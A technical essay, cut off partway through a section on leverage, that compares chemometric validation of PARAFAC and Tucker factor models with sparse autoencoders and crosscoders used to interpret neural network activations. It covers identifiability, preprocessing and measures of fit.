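# Chemometric validation checks for latent-factor models, applied to neural network features

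## Factor models of spectra and feature dictionaries of neural networks

A latent-factor model describes a large set of measurements as the sum of a few underlying signals, called factors or components. Analysts can't observe the factors directly, so they infer them from how the measurements vary together. A model can fit the measurements closely even when its factors correspond to nothing real. Chemists have faced this problem for decades, because they use such models to split the spectrum of a mixture into the spectra of its ingredients. Chemometrics, the statistics of chemical measurement, has a routine set of checks for whether the factors are real.

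Since 2023, researchers who study the internals of neural networks have fitted a close relative of chemists' latent-factor models to the numbers a network computes as it reads text, hoping to recover the separate concepts it uses. Their models have thousands or millions of factors, while a chemist's has perhaps five, but in both fields it is unclear whether the factors are real. Several of the chemists' checks already have counterparts for neural networks, though no published study appears to have applied all the chemists' checks to a network's factors.

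### Splitting a mixture by its fluorescence

A fluorophore is a substance that absorbs light at one wavelength, called the excitation wavelength, and emits light at a longer one, called the emission wavelength. A fluorometer steps through the excitation wavelengths and records an emission spectrum at each, so every water sample yields a table of brightness values by excitation and emission wavelength. Stacking these tables gives a three-way array, whose three directions, or modes, are samples, excitation wavelengths and emission wavelengths. Murphy, Stedmon and colleagues (2013) work through such an array in *Fluorescence spectroscopy and multi-way techniques. PARAFAC*, using 224 samples from four surveys of San Francisco Bay. With environmental samples like these, the analyst does not know in advance how many fluorophores are present or what they are.

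The usual model is PARAFAC, short for parallel factor analysis, which mathematicians also call CP decomposition:

x_ijk = Σ_f a_if b_jf c_kf + e_ijk

Here x_ijk is the brightness of sample i at emission wavelength j and excitation wavelength k, and the sum runs over F factors. Each factor has one vector per mode. The score a_if measures how much of factor f sample i contains, and the loadings b_f and c_f describe the factor's profile along the emission and excitation modes. The residual e_ijk is the part of x_ijk that the factors don't explain. In a valid model, the score is proportional to the concentration of one fluorophore, b_f is its emission spectrum up to a scaling constant, and c_f is proportional to how strongly it absorbs at each excitation wavelength. The standard fitting method, alternating least squares, holds two modes fixed, solves for the third by ordinary regression, and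 cycles through the modes until the fit converges.

That chemical reading depends on three assumptions, which Murphy and colleagues name variability, trilinearity and additivity. Variability means that no two fluorophores have identical spectra or vary in exact proportion to each other across the samples. Samples that differ mainly by dilution nearly violate this assumption, because dilution lowers all concentrations by the same factor. Trilinearity means that the same number of factors underlies every mode. For fluorescence, this requires that a substance's emission spectrum does not depend on the excitation wavelength, that its excitation spectrum does not depend on the emission wavelength, and that its brightness increases roughly in proportion to its concentration. Additivity means that the total signal is the sum of a fixed number of components.

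Trilinearity and additivity together make up Beer's law. If data depart far from it, the resulting factors are, according to the tutorial, "neither physically nor chemically meaningful". Real samples often depart from it because they scatter light, they absorb some of their own fluorescence, and the spectra of some fluorophores change with acidity.

A more general model relaxes the pairing of the vectors. Tucker (1966), in *Some Mathematical Notes on Three-Mode Factor Analysis*, set out the mathematics of what is now the Tucker model:

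x_ijk = Σ_p Σ_q Σ_r g_pqr a_ip b_jq c_kr + e_ijk

In PARAFAC, the first emission spectrum combines only with the first excitation spectrum and the first set of scores. In a Tucker model, any emission spectrum can combine with any excitation spectrum and any set of scores, and the core array g contains the weight of each combination. With two factors in each mode, the core has eight cells, and PARAFAC is the special case in which only g_111 and g_222 are nonzero. The modes of a Tucker model can also have different numbers of factors.

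Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tensor Methods for Language Models* that the larger model's individual vectors and core values have no direct interpretation, because multiplying the vectors of any mode by an invertible matrix and undoing the change in the core gives exactly the same reconstruction. Chemists still use the larger model to assess the smaller one, through a score called core consistency.

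### Splitting the activations of a network

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it holds a vector for each token, called the activation, which often has several thousand entries, called neurons here. Examining neurons one at a time explains little, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe two hypotheses that motivate the usual solution. The linear representation hypothesis is that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that an activation is approximately a weighted sum of such directions. The superposition hypothesis adds that a network has far more of these directions than neurons, so the directions have to overlap. Barez and colleagues treat both hypotheses as unproven. Neurons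 can respond to several concepts even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is the standard tool for finding the directions. It has two parts:

z = σ(W_in h + b_in)

ĥ = W_out z + b_out

The first line is the encoder, which maps an activation h to a much longer vector z, the sparse code, whose entries are almost all zero. The function σ produces the zeros. A common choice sets negative values to zero, and another keeps only the k largest values. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds the activation as a sum of the columns of W_out, each weighted by its entry in z. Each entry of z belongs to one learned unit, called a latent, and the matching column is that latent's decoder direction. Together, the columns form the dictionary. A latent is part of the SAE, and the word "feature" is best kept for the property of the network that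 the latent is supposed to represent, because the two may not coincide.

Training looks for the weights that minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

averaged over a large body of text. The first term is the squared size of the residual. (The "residual stream" of a transformer network, a running sum that its layers read from and write to, is a different thing.) The second term penalises the sum of the code's entries, and λ sets how heavily. SAEs that keep the k largest values need no such penalty, and k commonly lies between 32 and 150. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, an SAE eight times as wide has 32,768 latents, of which well under one per cent are active on any token. A dictionary with more directions than the activation has dimensions is called overcomplete.

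In PARAFAC, doubling a factor's scores and halving one of its loadings leaves the fit unchanged, so analysts fix the length of the loadings by convention. Fixing the length of the decoder directions matters more in an SAE with a penalty on the codes z, because training could otherwise shrink every code and lengthen every decoder direction to match, which would lower the penalty without making the codes sparser.

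An SAE covers a single layer. A crosscoder reads the activations h_ℓ of several layers at once and gives them one shared code:

z = σ(Σ_ℓ W_in^ℓ h_ℓ + b_in)

ĥ_ℓ = W_out^ℓ z + b_out^ℓ

A crosscoder gives each latent a separate decoder direction in each layer, and the lengths of these directions show where in the network the latent matters. Researchers also train crosscoders on two models, instead of on several layers of one model, to find what the models share.

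### What corresponds to what

Without its constant offset, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can be written in factor-analysis notation as h_tn = Σ_f z_tf d_nf + e_tn, with tokens in place of samples and neurons in place of wavelengths.

| Factor model | Fluorescence | SAE | Crosscoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | Water sample | Token | Token |
| Other modes | Emission and excitation wavelength | Neuron | Neuron and layer |
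| Score | Amount of one fluorophore in a sample | Latent activation: the latent's entry in the code for a token | Latent activation, shared by all layers |
| Loading | Emission spectrum, excitation spectrum | Decoder direction | One decoder direction per layer |
| Number of factors | A handful | Usually several times the number of neurons in the layer | Set in advance, usually very large |
| Residual | Brightness left unexplained | Part of the activation not rebuilt | The same, layer by layer |
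| What singles out one solution | Distinct variation in three modes | Sparsity of the code | Sparsity of the code |

PARAFAC scores correspond only loosely to the feature activations of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). PARAFAC fits each sample's scores to that sample by least squares, whereas an SAE computes its activations with a fixed encoder, which may miss the best activations even when the dictionary is right. The encoder is therefore a source of error that PARAFAC doesn't have.

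The crosscoder is the other loose match. Its data form a three-way array of tokens, layers and neurons, but the crosscoder is a two-way model. PARAFAC would give each factor a single direction among the neurons and one strength per layer, while a crosscoder lets the direction change freely from one layer to the next. If the layers are placed side by side, so that each row is a token and each column a layer–neuron pair, the crosscoder is the same model as the SAE on a wider table, so it lacks the protection that PARAFAC gets from having three modes.

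### Why two modes leave the factors free to rotate

That protection concerns an old weakness of factor analysis. Take two fluorophores with emission spectra (4, 1) and (1, 4) at two wavelengths, and measure them at a single excitation wavelength, so that the data have only two modes. A sample with 3 units of the first and 1 of the second gives

3 × (4, 1) + 1 × (1, 4) = (13, 7).

Now replace the spectra by their sum, (5, 5), and their difference, (3, −3). The same sample becomes

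2 × (5, 5) + 1 × (3, −3) = (13, 7).

The fit is identical, and the same substitution works for every sample. In matrix form the data are ABᵀ, and for any invertible matrix T the product (AT)(T⁻¹Bᵀ) is the same table, which is called rotational ambiguity. A chemist would reject (3, −3) because no spectrum is negative, but the ambiguity remains because the pair (4.2, 1.8) and (1, 4) is positive everywhere and reproduces the sample with scores 3 and 0.4.

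Principal component analysis, the most familiar two-way method, gets a single solution by requiring that the factors be orthogonal and that each in turn explain as much variance as possible. Harshman and Lundy (1994), in *PARAFAC*, call such restrictions "mathematically convenient but empirically implausible". The spectra of chemicals in a mixture, for instance, need not be orthogonal.

A third mode removes the ambiguity without any such requirement. Suppose that at a second excitation wavelength the first fluorophore shines twice as brightly as before and the second half as brightly. The contributions of the true spectra then change by the same two ratios, 2 and 0.5, in every sample, but the weights on the sum and difference change by ratios that vary from sample to sample. For the sample above, the weights go from 2 and 1 to 3.25 and 2.75, ratios of about 1.6 and 2.8. For a sample with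 1 unit of the first fluorophore and 3 of the second, they go from 2 and −1 to 1.75 and 0.25, ratios of about 0.9 and −0.25. PARAFAC allows only one ratio per factor, the same for all samples, so the rotated pair no longer fits and only the true spectra do.

Joseph Kruskal's condition, from the 1970s, states how much variation is enough. It uses the k-rank of a matrix, which is the largest number k such that every set of k columns is linearly independent. Write A, B and C for the matrices whose columns are the factors' vectors in the three modes. An exact PARAFAC solution with F factors is unique, apart from the order and scale of the factors, if

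k_A + k_B + k_C ≥ 2F + 2.

In the example F is 2, so the right-hand side is 6. The two samples give score columns (3, 1) and (1, 3), the emission spectra are (4, 1) and (1, 4), and the excitation loadings are (1, 2) and (1, 0.5). The two columns in each mode are not proportional, so each k-rank is 2. The sum is therefore 6, and the condition just holds. If both fluorophores instead doubled in brightness at the second excitation wavelength, their excitation loadings would be proportional, k_C would drop to 1, and the sum would drop to 5. The rotational freedom would in fact return, because the second table would be the first one doubled.

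With more factors, the k-ranks can fall below their maximum and still meet the condition. Five factors need a total of 12, and three modes can supply up to 15. Tarasov and colleagues note that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and in their version for N modes the right-hand side is 2F + N − 1. For an ordinary two-way table this is 2F + 1, but two k-ranks add up to at most 2F, so no two-way table can meet the condition.

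The theorem applies to data without error. Harshman and Lundy warn that noise in real measurements can produce a solution that looks unique but is specific to the sample, even when the underlying factors do not determine a single solution. As a safeguard, they recommend fitting the model to random halves of the data and comparing the results.

### What sparsity can and cannot settle

An SAE has only two modes, so it relies on sparsity to keep its dictionary from rotating. For example, two tokens with codes (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have one active latent. If the two decoder directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each token needs both latents, with entries of about 0.71 in absolute value, and one of the four entries is negative. The reconstruction is as good as before, but the code is no longer sparse, and the sum of its absolute entries rises from 1 to 1.41 for each token. If the network uses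 only a few directions at a time, most rotations make the code worse in this way, and training will select against them.

The argument is weaker for an overcomplete dictionary. Suppose a dictionary has three directions in a plane, (1, 0), (0, 1) and, halfway between them, (0.71, 0.71). The activation (2, 1) can be written as 2 of the first plus 1 of the second, or as 1 of the first plus 1.41 of the third. Both codes are exact and positive, and both have two active latents, so keeping only the two largest values in an SAE does not favor either code. A penalty on the sum of the values favors the second code, because 2.41 is less than 3, regardless of which pair the network used.

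Mathematicians have worked out when this cannot happen, and Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, carry their results over to SAEs. The classical requirement, the restricted isometry property, is that for every code z with at most k active entries

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for some small δ, where D is the dictionary. Roughly, any k directions must be nearly at right angles to one another. Nobody can check this directly, since 32,768 latents taken 32 at a time make about 10^109 combinations. Nelson and colleagues therefore ask for it only on combinations that turn up in the data, and prove that dictionary and codes are then nearly unique, apart from the order and sign of the latents, given low reconstruction error and enough variety in which latents occur together. In particular, no two latents may always appear as a pair. This is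 close kin to the chemists' variability assumption.

The same work also proves that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well and still activate different latents on the same inputs, so matching dictionaries do not guarantee matching codes. Its modified SAEs were more stable than standard ones and left smaller residuals. This is good evidence that SAEs can come close to meeting the condition in practice, but weaker evidence about the many dictionaries trained without those modifications. Barez and colleagues are more doubtful about language models in general, where they think closely overlapping directions are probably unavoidable. Dictionaries trained from different random starting values do often differ.

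### Where the checks came from

Psychologists were the first to encounter the problem. In 1944 Raymond Cattell argued that if the same factors appear in two data sets in different proportions, only one orientation of the factors will show the proportional change. The fluorescence example above relies on the same argument. Richard Harshman developed the idea into PARAFAC in 1970, and J. Douglas Carroll and Jih-Jie Chang independently arrived at the same model that year. Harshman's group also made testing part of the method. Harshman and De Sarbo's *An Application of PARAFAC to a Small Sample Problem* (1984) demonstrates split-half checks on data from a pilot marketing study meant to help choose a celebrity spokesperson. In the study, 34 people rated 25 cars and celebrities on 39 scales.

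*Overview of constrained PARAFAC models* (Favier and de Almeida, 2014) describes chemists' growing use of multi-way models from the 1990s and points to the work of Rasmus Bro and Age Smilde. Bro and his colleagues supplied much of the software and the core consistency score. By 2011 and 2012, Murphy and colleagues counted 238 studies that applied PARAFAC to real data, more than 70 per cent of them to fluorescence.

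The chemists started with an advantage because they knew that the water contained molecules, regardless of what the model found. Harshman and Lundy remark that applications of this kind take the existence of true factors for granted. For psychological data, they had to explain when a unique solution should be believed, and they gave three requirements. The condition that makes the solution unique should reflect something known or expected about the causes at work, it should be possible for a data set to fail that condition, and the result should have no other plausible explanation.

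SAEs meet these requirements unevenly. It is reasonable to expect only a few concepts to bear on any one token, but the usual penalty on the sum of the code's entries is partly a convenience, since a penalty on the number of active latents provides no useful gradient for training. Some dictionaries fail when tested by refitting. The third requirement is the hardest. Barez and colleagues note that dictionary methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition, so an interpretable latent is poor evidence for the assumptions about the network that motivated the search.

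A low reconstruction error cannot make up for this, because rival dictionaries may have the same error. Confidence in the larger project has also declined. In December 2026, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had shifted its priorities over the past year from fully decomposing networks into components to nearer-term safety work. For researchers who still use dictionaries, Barez and colleagues recommend reporting how many latents never activate, how many duplicate one another and how many reappear when the random seed is changed. They also recommend presenting the result as one approximate decomposition among several that may be equally valid.

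## Arranging and preparing the activations

Before fitting a dictionary, an analyst must choose which activations to collect, how to arrange them in an array, and whether to rescale them. These choices affect every later check. An artefact left in the data can appear as a factor, and rescaling can raise or lower the fit without making the factors more accurate.

### Choosing the array

The simplest array has two modes, tokens and neurons, and covers one layer of one model. Researchers usually decompose it with an SAE, but *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) describes using semi-nonnegative matrix factorization, in which only one of the two sets of vectors has to be nonnegative.

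Working one layer at a time has a drawback. A feature that persists through ten layers should appear in ten separate dictionaries, and it is hard to tell which latents belong together. Adding layers as a third mode avoids the matching, and there are three ways to do it:

| Model | What latent f contributes at token t and layer ℓ | What can change between layers |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer SAE | z_tℓf d_f | The activation |
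| Crosscoder | z_tf d_ℓf | The direction |
| PARAFAC | z_tf c_ℓf d_f | A strength, in the same ratio for every token |

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, introduced the multi-layer SAE, which treats each layer's activation as a separate sample. They first tried joining the layers' activations end to end, as a crosscoder does, but stopped because they couldn't tell from a single code for all layers at which layers a latent was active. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, compared a crosscoder on an 18-layer model with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a clearly lower loss. When both were trained with a lot of computation, the crosscoder needed about twice as much as the separate SAEs to reach the same loss.

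The third mode can also be a set of models. Lindsey and colleagues fitted a crosscoder with a million latents to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Each model had between four and five thousand latents that were almost exclusive to it, and the two models shared the rest. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) applies crosscoders to snapshots from one model's training. In all these arrays, a row has to mean the same thing in every model. *Open source replication of Anthropic's crosscoder paper* therefore avoids applying the official chat format to only the chat model, because the two models would then read different tokens before the text of interest.

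### When one direction can serve every layer

A PARAFAC model of the token × layer × neuron array is a restricted crosscoder. Leaving out the constant offsets, a crosscoder is

h_tℓn = Σ_f z_tf d_ℓnf + e_tℓn

and PARAFAC is

h_tℓn = Σ_f z_tf c_ℓf d_nf + e_tℓn.

The crosscoder and PARAFAC models are identical if d_ℓnf = c_ℓf d_nf, that is, if a latent's decoder direction at each layer is the same vector d_f scaled by c_ℓf. With eight layers of 1,024 neurons, a crosscoder latent has 8,192 decoder weights, while a PARAFAC factor has 1,032.

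The restriction is plausible if a layer passes a feature on unchanged except in strength. Lindsey and colleagues found that this often isn't the case, even though each layer adds its output to the residual stream rather than replacing it. Most decoder directions were much more stable across layers than chance would predict, but they still drifted substantially, even between layers where the latent stayed strong. Some latents lasted through the whole model while their directions changed rapidly.

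PARAFAC also requires a latent to have the same relative strengths across layers for every token. Harshman and Lundy call this system variation, in contrast to object variation, where each object has its own pattern along the third mode. Lawson and colleagues expected latents to switch on at some layer and stay on. Across ten million tokens, most latents were active at several layers, but on any one token a latent was usually active at a single layer, which varied between tokens. This is closer to object variation, although the variance across layers for a single token was only about 1 to 10 per cent of the latent's overall variance across layers. Some of the switching may come from the method, because their SAEs kept only the 32 largest values and a latent that just missed the cut counted as inactive.

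If an analyst fits PARAFAC anyway, several factors are needed to represent a drifting feature. Each factor has its own direction, but their scores are nearly the same on every token. Because the score vectors are almost proportional, the k-rank of the score matrix is close to 1, and the factors can again rotate among themselves.

Kruskal's condition cannot guarantee uniqueness for a large dictionary, even if the activations have a perfect PARAFAC structure. With F factors, eight layers and 1,024 neurons, the three k-ranks sum to at most F + 8 + 1,024. The condition requires a sum of at least 2F + 2, so it can hold for no more than 1,030 factors. A larger dictionary might still be unique, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary, but proving so would require sparsity or some other argument.

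The restriction looks safer for a model and its fine-tuned version. Lindsey and colleagues found that almost all the latents shared by the original and fine-tuned versions of Claude 3 Sonnet had closely aligned directions in the two models, although a few thousand had very low or negative correlations. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues forced about 10,000 of 250,000 latents to use one decoder vector for both models, and gave them a lighter sparsity penalty. These latents are PARAFAC factors with equal strength in the two models. They captured much of what the models had in common, and the latents exclusive to one model became easier to interpret. A shared direction has no meaning for two models trained independently, because neuron 5 of one model has no particular relation to neuron 5 of the other.

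An analyst could test the restriction on a trained crosscoder by putting each latent's decoder directions in a matrix, one row per layer, and computing the largest share of the matrix's sum of squares that a single direction can explain. The share is 1 if the rows are rescaled copies of one another. For two layers whose directions have equal length and a cosine of 0.8, it is 0.9.

### Crosscoders with factorized weights

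Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, tried a looser way of linking the layers. They trained crosscoders on the residual stream at eight middle layers each of GPT2-Small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma2-2B. Every crosscoder had 16,384 latents, with 64 active per token.

They used two measures of how widely a latent spreads over the layers. Norm coherence uses the lengths of its decoder directions:

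c_norm = Σ_ℓ ‖d_ℓ‖ / max_ℓ ‖d_ℓ‖

Functional coherence uses the effect of setting one layer's input to zero. If z is the latent's activation and z₋ℓ its activation without layer ℓ, then

S_ℓ = average over tokens of |(z − z₋ℓ) / (z + ε)|

c_func = Σ_ℓ S_ℓ / max_ℓ S_ℓ

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With eight layers, both measures run from 1, for a latent confined to one layer, to 8, for one spread evenly. Suppose that zeroing one layer changes a latent's activation by 90 per cent and zeroing any of the other seven changes it by 10 per cent. Its functional coherence is (0.9 + 0.7)/0.9, or about 1.8, even if its decoder directions are all equally long and its norm coherence is 8. Anyone reusing the measure should average only over tokens where the latent is active. Demou and colleagues set ε to 10⁻⁸, so a latent that is off and switches on when a layer disappears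 would otherwise produce an enormous ratio.

On Pythia-410M, standard crosscoders averaged above 7 on norm coherence, which concerns the decoder that writes to the layers, and about 2 on functional coherence, which concerns the encoder that reads from them. Low functional coherence shows that a latent depends on few layers for its input, but the feature may still be present in the others. If a feature persists through eight layers, the encoder can detect it at one of them and the decoder can still rebuild it at all eight. Lindsey and colleagues deliberately built a crosscoder that works this way, with each latent reading from one layer and writing to that layer and all later ones. Demou and colleagues conclude more broadly that crosscoders largely fail to find features that span layers, which the evidence does not establish.

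Demou and colleagues made two changes. The first, tensor factorization, treats the encoder weights as a three-way array of neurons, latents and layers, and does the same for the decoder weights. Their main version, the tensor ring, computes each weight from three small matrices:

w_nfℓ = trace(G_n H_f K_ℓ)

Each neuron has its own matrix G_n, each latent its own H_f and each layer its own K_ℓ. All latents share the G and K matrices, so a training step that adjusts these for one latent also changes the others. The factorized crosscoders had about as many parameters as the standard ones. On Pythia-410M, H_f alone has 302 × 27 = 8,154 entries, nearly as many as the 8,192 decoder weights of an ordinary latent. The factorization therefore probably helps more by linking the latents during training than by limiting what any one latent can represent.

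The second change, layer masking, sets each layer's input to zero with 5 per cent probability during training but still requires the crosscoder to reconstruct all eight layers. If a latent reads from only one layer, it is lost when that layer is masked, and the reconstruction gets worse. Neither change alone raised functional coherence, but together they roughly doubled it.

The table gives the mean squared reconstruction error, followed by the average F1 score on six text-classification tasks, such as recognising a text's language or a review's sentiment. F1, shown here as a percentage, combines precision and recall. Each task used only the latent that best separated the classes. "CP" is a second factorization, described below.

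| Model | SAE | Standard crosscoder | Tensor ring | Tensor ring, masked | CP | CP, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Small | 0.53 / 65.7 | 0.64 / 67.6 | 0.32 / 78.3 | 0.33 / 73.5 | 0.32 / 74.3 | 0.33 / 69.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.03 / 65.0 | 0.05 / 47.4 | 0.03 / 74.3 | 0.03 / 68.1 | 0.03 / 77.5 | 0.03 / 65.6 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.22 / 64.6 | 0.31 / 47.0 | 0.22 / 78.4 | 0.23 / 71.2 | 0.22 / 76.2 | 0.23 / 65.8 |
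| Gemma2-2B | 1.58 / 64.8 | 3.29 / 51.2 | 2.03 / 81.9 | 2.07 / 73.0 | 2.05 / 79.0 | 2.05 / 65.4 |

Factorization cut the crosscoder's error by about 30 to 50 per cent and raised its F1 score by at least 6 points on every model, though on Gemma2-2B the separate SAEs still had the lowest error. Adding masking lowered F1 by 5 to 14 points, so the best classifiers were the factorized crosscoders without masking. Their functional coherence was no higher than the standard crosscoder's, so reading from more layers can't explain the improvement.

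Demou and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, to classify each latent by whether the tokens that most activated it shared a meaning or only a surface pattern. The masked tensor-ring crosscoders had 3 to 13 times as many meaningful latents as the standard ones. On Gemma2-2B, the number rose from 405 to 3,319. A latent for US states and cities had a high functional coherence of 6.9, while a digit detector scored 1.0. This fits the view that coherent latents are more meaningful. But the comparison covered only the standard crosscoder and the version with both masking and factorization, so the counts can't separate the effects of the two changes.

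The CP version replaces the tensor ring with a sum of products, w_nfℓ = Σ_r a_nr b_fr c_ℓr. CP is another name for PARAFAC, but here it models the crosscoder's weights, not the activations. Each latent mixes thousands of shared terms (7,707 on Pythia-410M), so its direction can still change from layer to layer. CP matched the tensor ring on reconstruction but had lower F1 scores on three of the four models. Compression to an eighth of the parameters raised CP's error on Pythia-410M by about 40 per cent and more than doubled the tensor ring's.

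Each variant in the main comparison was trained only once, so how much the scores vary with the random seed is unknown. The gap between standard and factorized crosscoders is wide and appears on all four models, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The differences of 2 to 4 points between the two factorizations could much more easily be due to chance.

No one appears to have fitted PARAFAC directly to a layered activation array. In their 2026 survey, Tarasov and colleagues call interpretability one of the least developed uses of tensor methods. They discuss three substantive works, none of which fits such a model.

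### Removing artefacts first

After building the array, chemists clean it in a set order. *Decomposition routines for Excitation Emission Matrices*, the worked appendix to a tutorial by Murphy, Stedmon and colleagues (2013), recommends cutting noisy wavelengths, then removing scattered light, then outlying samples, and then normalising.

Scattered light is a problem for PARAFAC because it is often much brighter than fluorescence and does not have the shape the model assumes. Rayleigh scatter appears where the emission and excitation wavelengths are equal, as a diagonal stripe across each sample's table. A single factor is the product of one emission profile and one excitation profile, so it cannot form a diagonal, and the model would need several factors to approximate the stripe. Chemists usually delete the main stripe and treat the cells as missing. Weaker stripes can cross fluorescence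 peaks, where chemists often replace the deleted values by interpolating from either side. This can make a narrow peak look broader than it is.

In the San Francisco Bay data, Murphy and colleagues also dropped emission wavelengths above 600 nanometres and excitation wavelengths below 250. They removed the field blanks and the samples from tributaries, which were extreme outliers among the bay samples. One sample had a sharp peak at just two excitation wavelengths, a sign of an instrument fault, so they deleted those two scans and kept the rest of the sample.

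For activations, the nearest equivalent is to leave out token positions with known artefacts, such as the start of a sequence, where some models produce very large activations. This parallel rests on argument rather than a published comparison. The analyst usually drops the whole token, so there are no missing values to fill in. Excluding these tokens prevents them from skewing the dictionary or producing latents specific to them. However, the later checks then don't test how the dictionary handles these tokens, so it is worth setting them aside and running them through the finished encoder.

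The order of removing outliers and scaling matters for activations too, because the means and scales depend on which tokens are included. If one token in a thousand has an activation 100 times as long as the others, it more than triples the root-mean-square length. Dividing by that length before removing the token would leave every other activation at less than a third of its intended length.

### Correcting bias and subtracting the mean

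A fluorometer doesn't transmit all wavelengths equally, so chemists multiply each sample's table by correction values for the instrument. Each value is the product of an excitation term and an emission term, so omitting this correction distorts the spectra but does not create extra PARAFAC factors. Chemists also correct for light that the sample itself absorbs. This second correction depends on the sample as well as the wavelengths, and without it the data are no longer trilinear. Murphy and colleagues cite a survey of 554 Swedish lakes in which more than 97 per cent needed this correction at 250 nanometres.

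Activations also have a systematic offset, because their average over many tokens is generally not zero. Subtracting this mean is more like subtracting the reading of a pure-water blank, as chemists do, than like instrument correction, because it removes something added to the signal rather than something that multiplied it. Bro and Smilde (2003) explain in *Centering and scaling in component analysis* that centring amounts to assuming a model with offsets. In an SAE, the decoder's constant b_out serves as the offset, and a crosscoder has one such constant for each layer.

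PARAFAC has no constant term to absorb the mean. In a layered array, the mean over tokens is a different vector at each layer, and one factor can reproduce it only if those vectors are rescaled copies of one another. Otherwise the model uses several factors to fit the mean, and these will look stable when the analyst refits the model, because every sample of text contains the same mean. An unsubtracted mean can also inflate the cosines between directions. Lawson and colleagues subtracted each layer's mean before computing cosines between adjacent layers, to control for changes in the length of the activations.

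Centring also changes the codes. If a latent is 5 on one token in a thousand and 0 on the rest, its mean is 0.005 and centring hardly affects it. If it is 5 on half the tokens, its centred values are 2.5 and −2.5, and a nonnegative sparse code can no longer represent them with a single latent unless the offset shifts them back.

### Scaling samples and layers

In the bay data, models with more than four components had strongly correlated scores, a sign that much of the variation between samples came from dilution. Murphy and colleagues therefore divided each sample by its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared values. This gives weak and strong samples similar influence and helps the model separate factors that otherwise rise and fall together. After validating the model, they multiplied the scores by the same norms to recover the real concentrations. They advise analysts who later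 remove a sample, or part of one, to normalise again from the unscaled data.

Dividing each activation by its norm is the direct counterpart of normalising samples in chemometrics. It evens out the leverage of different tokens and makes each residual an error relative to the activation's norm. It also gives more weight to any noise in the weakest activations. Chemists have the same problem with blanks, which contain little besides noise but would count as much as any other sample after normalising.

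Scaling can also correct an imbalance between layers. Lawson and colleagues confirmed that activation vectors grow longer with depth, so an ordinary squared error would give the later layers more weight. They standardised the activations and divided the error by the variance. Lindsey and colleagues normalised each layer separately so that all layers would contribute comparably to the loss.

Scaling the activations by layer directly affects norm coherence. Suppose a latent accounts for the same proportion of the activation in two layers, but activations in the second are four times as long. Its decoder directions have lengths 1 and 4, so its norm coherence is 5/4, or 1.25. After scaling by layer, the lengths are equal and the norm coherence is 2. Functional coherence would not change if the encoder weights compensated exactly for the new scale, but retraining on the scaled data could still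 produce different latents.

Centring and scaling can also undo each other. Eigenvector's *Advanced Preprocessing*, a guide from a chemometrics software company, notes that scaling within a mode disturbs centring across that mode but not across the others. An analyst can subtract the mean over tokens and then scale by layer without disturbing the centring, but scaling each token makes the means nonzero again. For example, if a neuron has centred values of −2, 1 and 1 on three tokens whose activation vectors have norms of 4, 1 and 2, dividing by the norms gives −0.5, 1 and 0.5, which average 0.33. Centring again changes the norms, so the analyst may need to repeat the two steps until the means and norms settle.

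### Why fit percentages do not carry over

The usual measure of fit is the percentage of the data's squared size that the model explains:

100 × (1 − Σe² / Σx²)

Preprocessing changes both the sum of squared residuals and the sum of squared activations, so it can change the percentage of variation a model explains. Suppose the squared activations add up to 100, of which the mean accounts for 90, and two models both leave squared residuals of 5. The model of the uncentred data explains 95 per cent. Centring reduces the total to 10, so the model of the centred data explains only 50 per cent, with the same error. Scaling has a similar effect because it changes how much each token or layer contributes to the sums. Murphy and colleagues warn that a normalised data set may have a lower fit than the original even when the model is no weaker.

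Lawson and colleagues used a learned transformation called the tuned lens to map each layer's activations towards the coordinates of the final layer before fitting. On Pythia-410M, this reduced the unexplained variance, measured on the transformed activations, from 8.1 to 7.3 per cent. But when they put the reconstructions back into the network, its text-prediction loss increased by 0.83, compared with 0.41 without the transformation.

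A high percentage of explained variance can be misleading even without a change of scale. Demou and colleagues' standard crosscoder explained 98.6 per cent of the variance on Pythia-410M, but the average cosine between an activation and its reconstruction was 0.87. For a token with that cosine, even the best rescaling of the reconstruction would recover only about 76 per cent of the activation's squared length. The two figures probably differ because a few very large activations dominate the total variance.

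To compare models fitted to differently prepared data, an analyst should undo the scaling, add back any mean, and compute the residuals in the original units on the same tokens. The increase in the network's prediction loss is a useful second measure because it doesn't depend on the units of the activations.

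## Checking for dominant inputs and leftover structure

After fitting a first model, chemists check each sample's residual and its leverage, which measures how strongly that sample can pull the factors towards itself. Both can be calculated from the fitted model, so the check takes little extra computation. Interpretability researchers have studied the residuals of SAEs closely, but no one appears to have published leverages for the tokens used to train a dictionary, so the leverage part of the comparison relies on arithmetic.

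### How leverage works

Put the scores in a matrix A, with one row per sample and one column per factor. The leverages are

h = diag(A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ)

(In this section, h is leverage and x is an activation.) The leverage formula comes from ordinary regression. If we fix the scores of a two-way model and refit the loadings by least squares, the fitted values are the data multiplied by A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ, where A is the score matrix. Raising one measurement in sample i by 1 therefore raises its fitted value by h_i. When h_i is near 0, the fit to sample i depends almost entirely on the other samples, and when h_i is 1, the model reproduces sample i exactly, whatever its values are.

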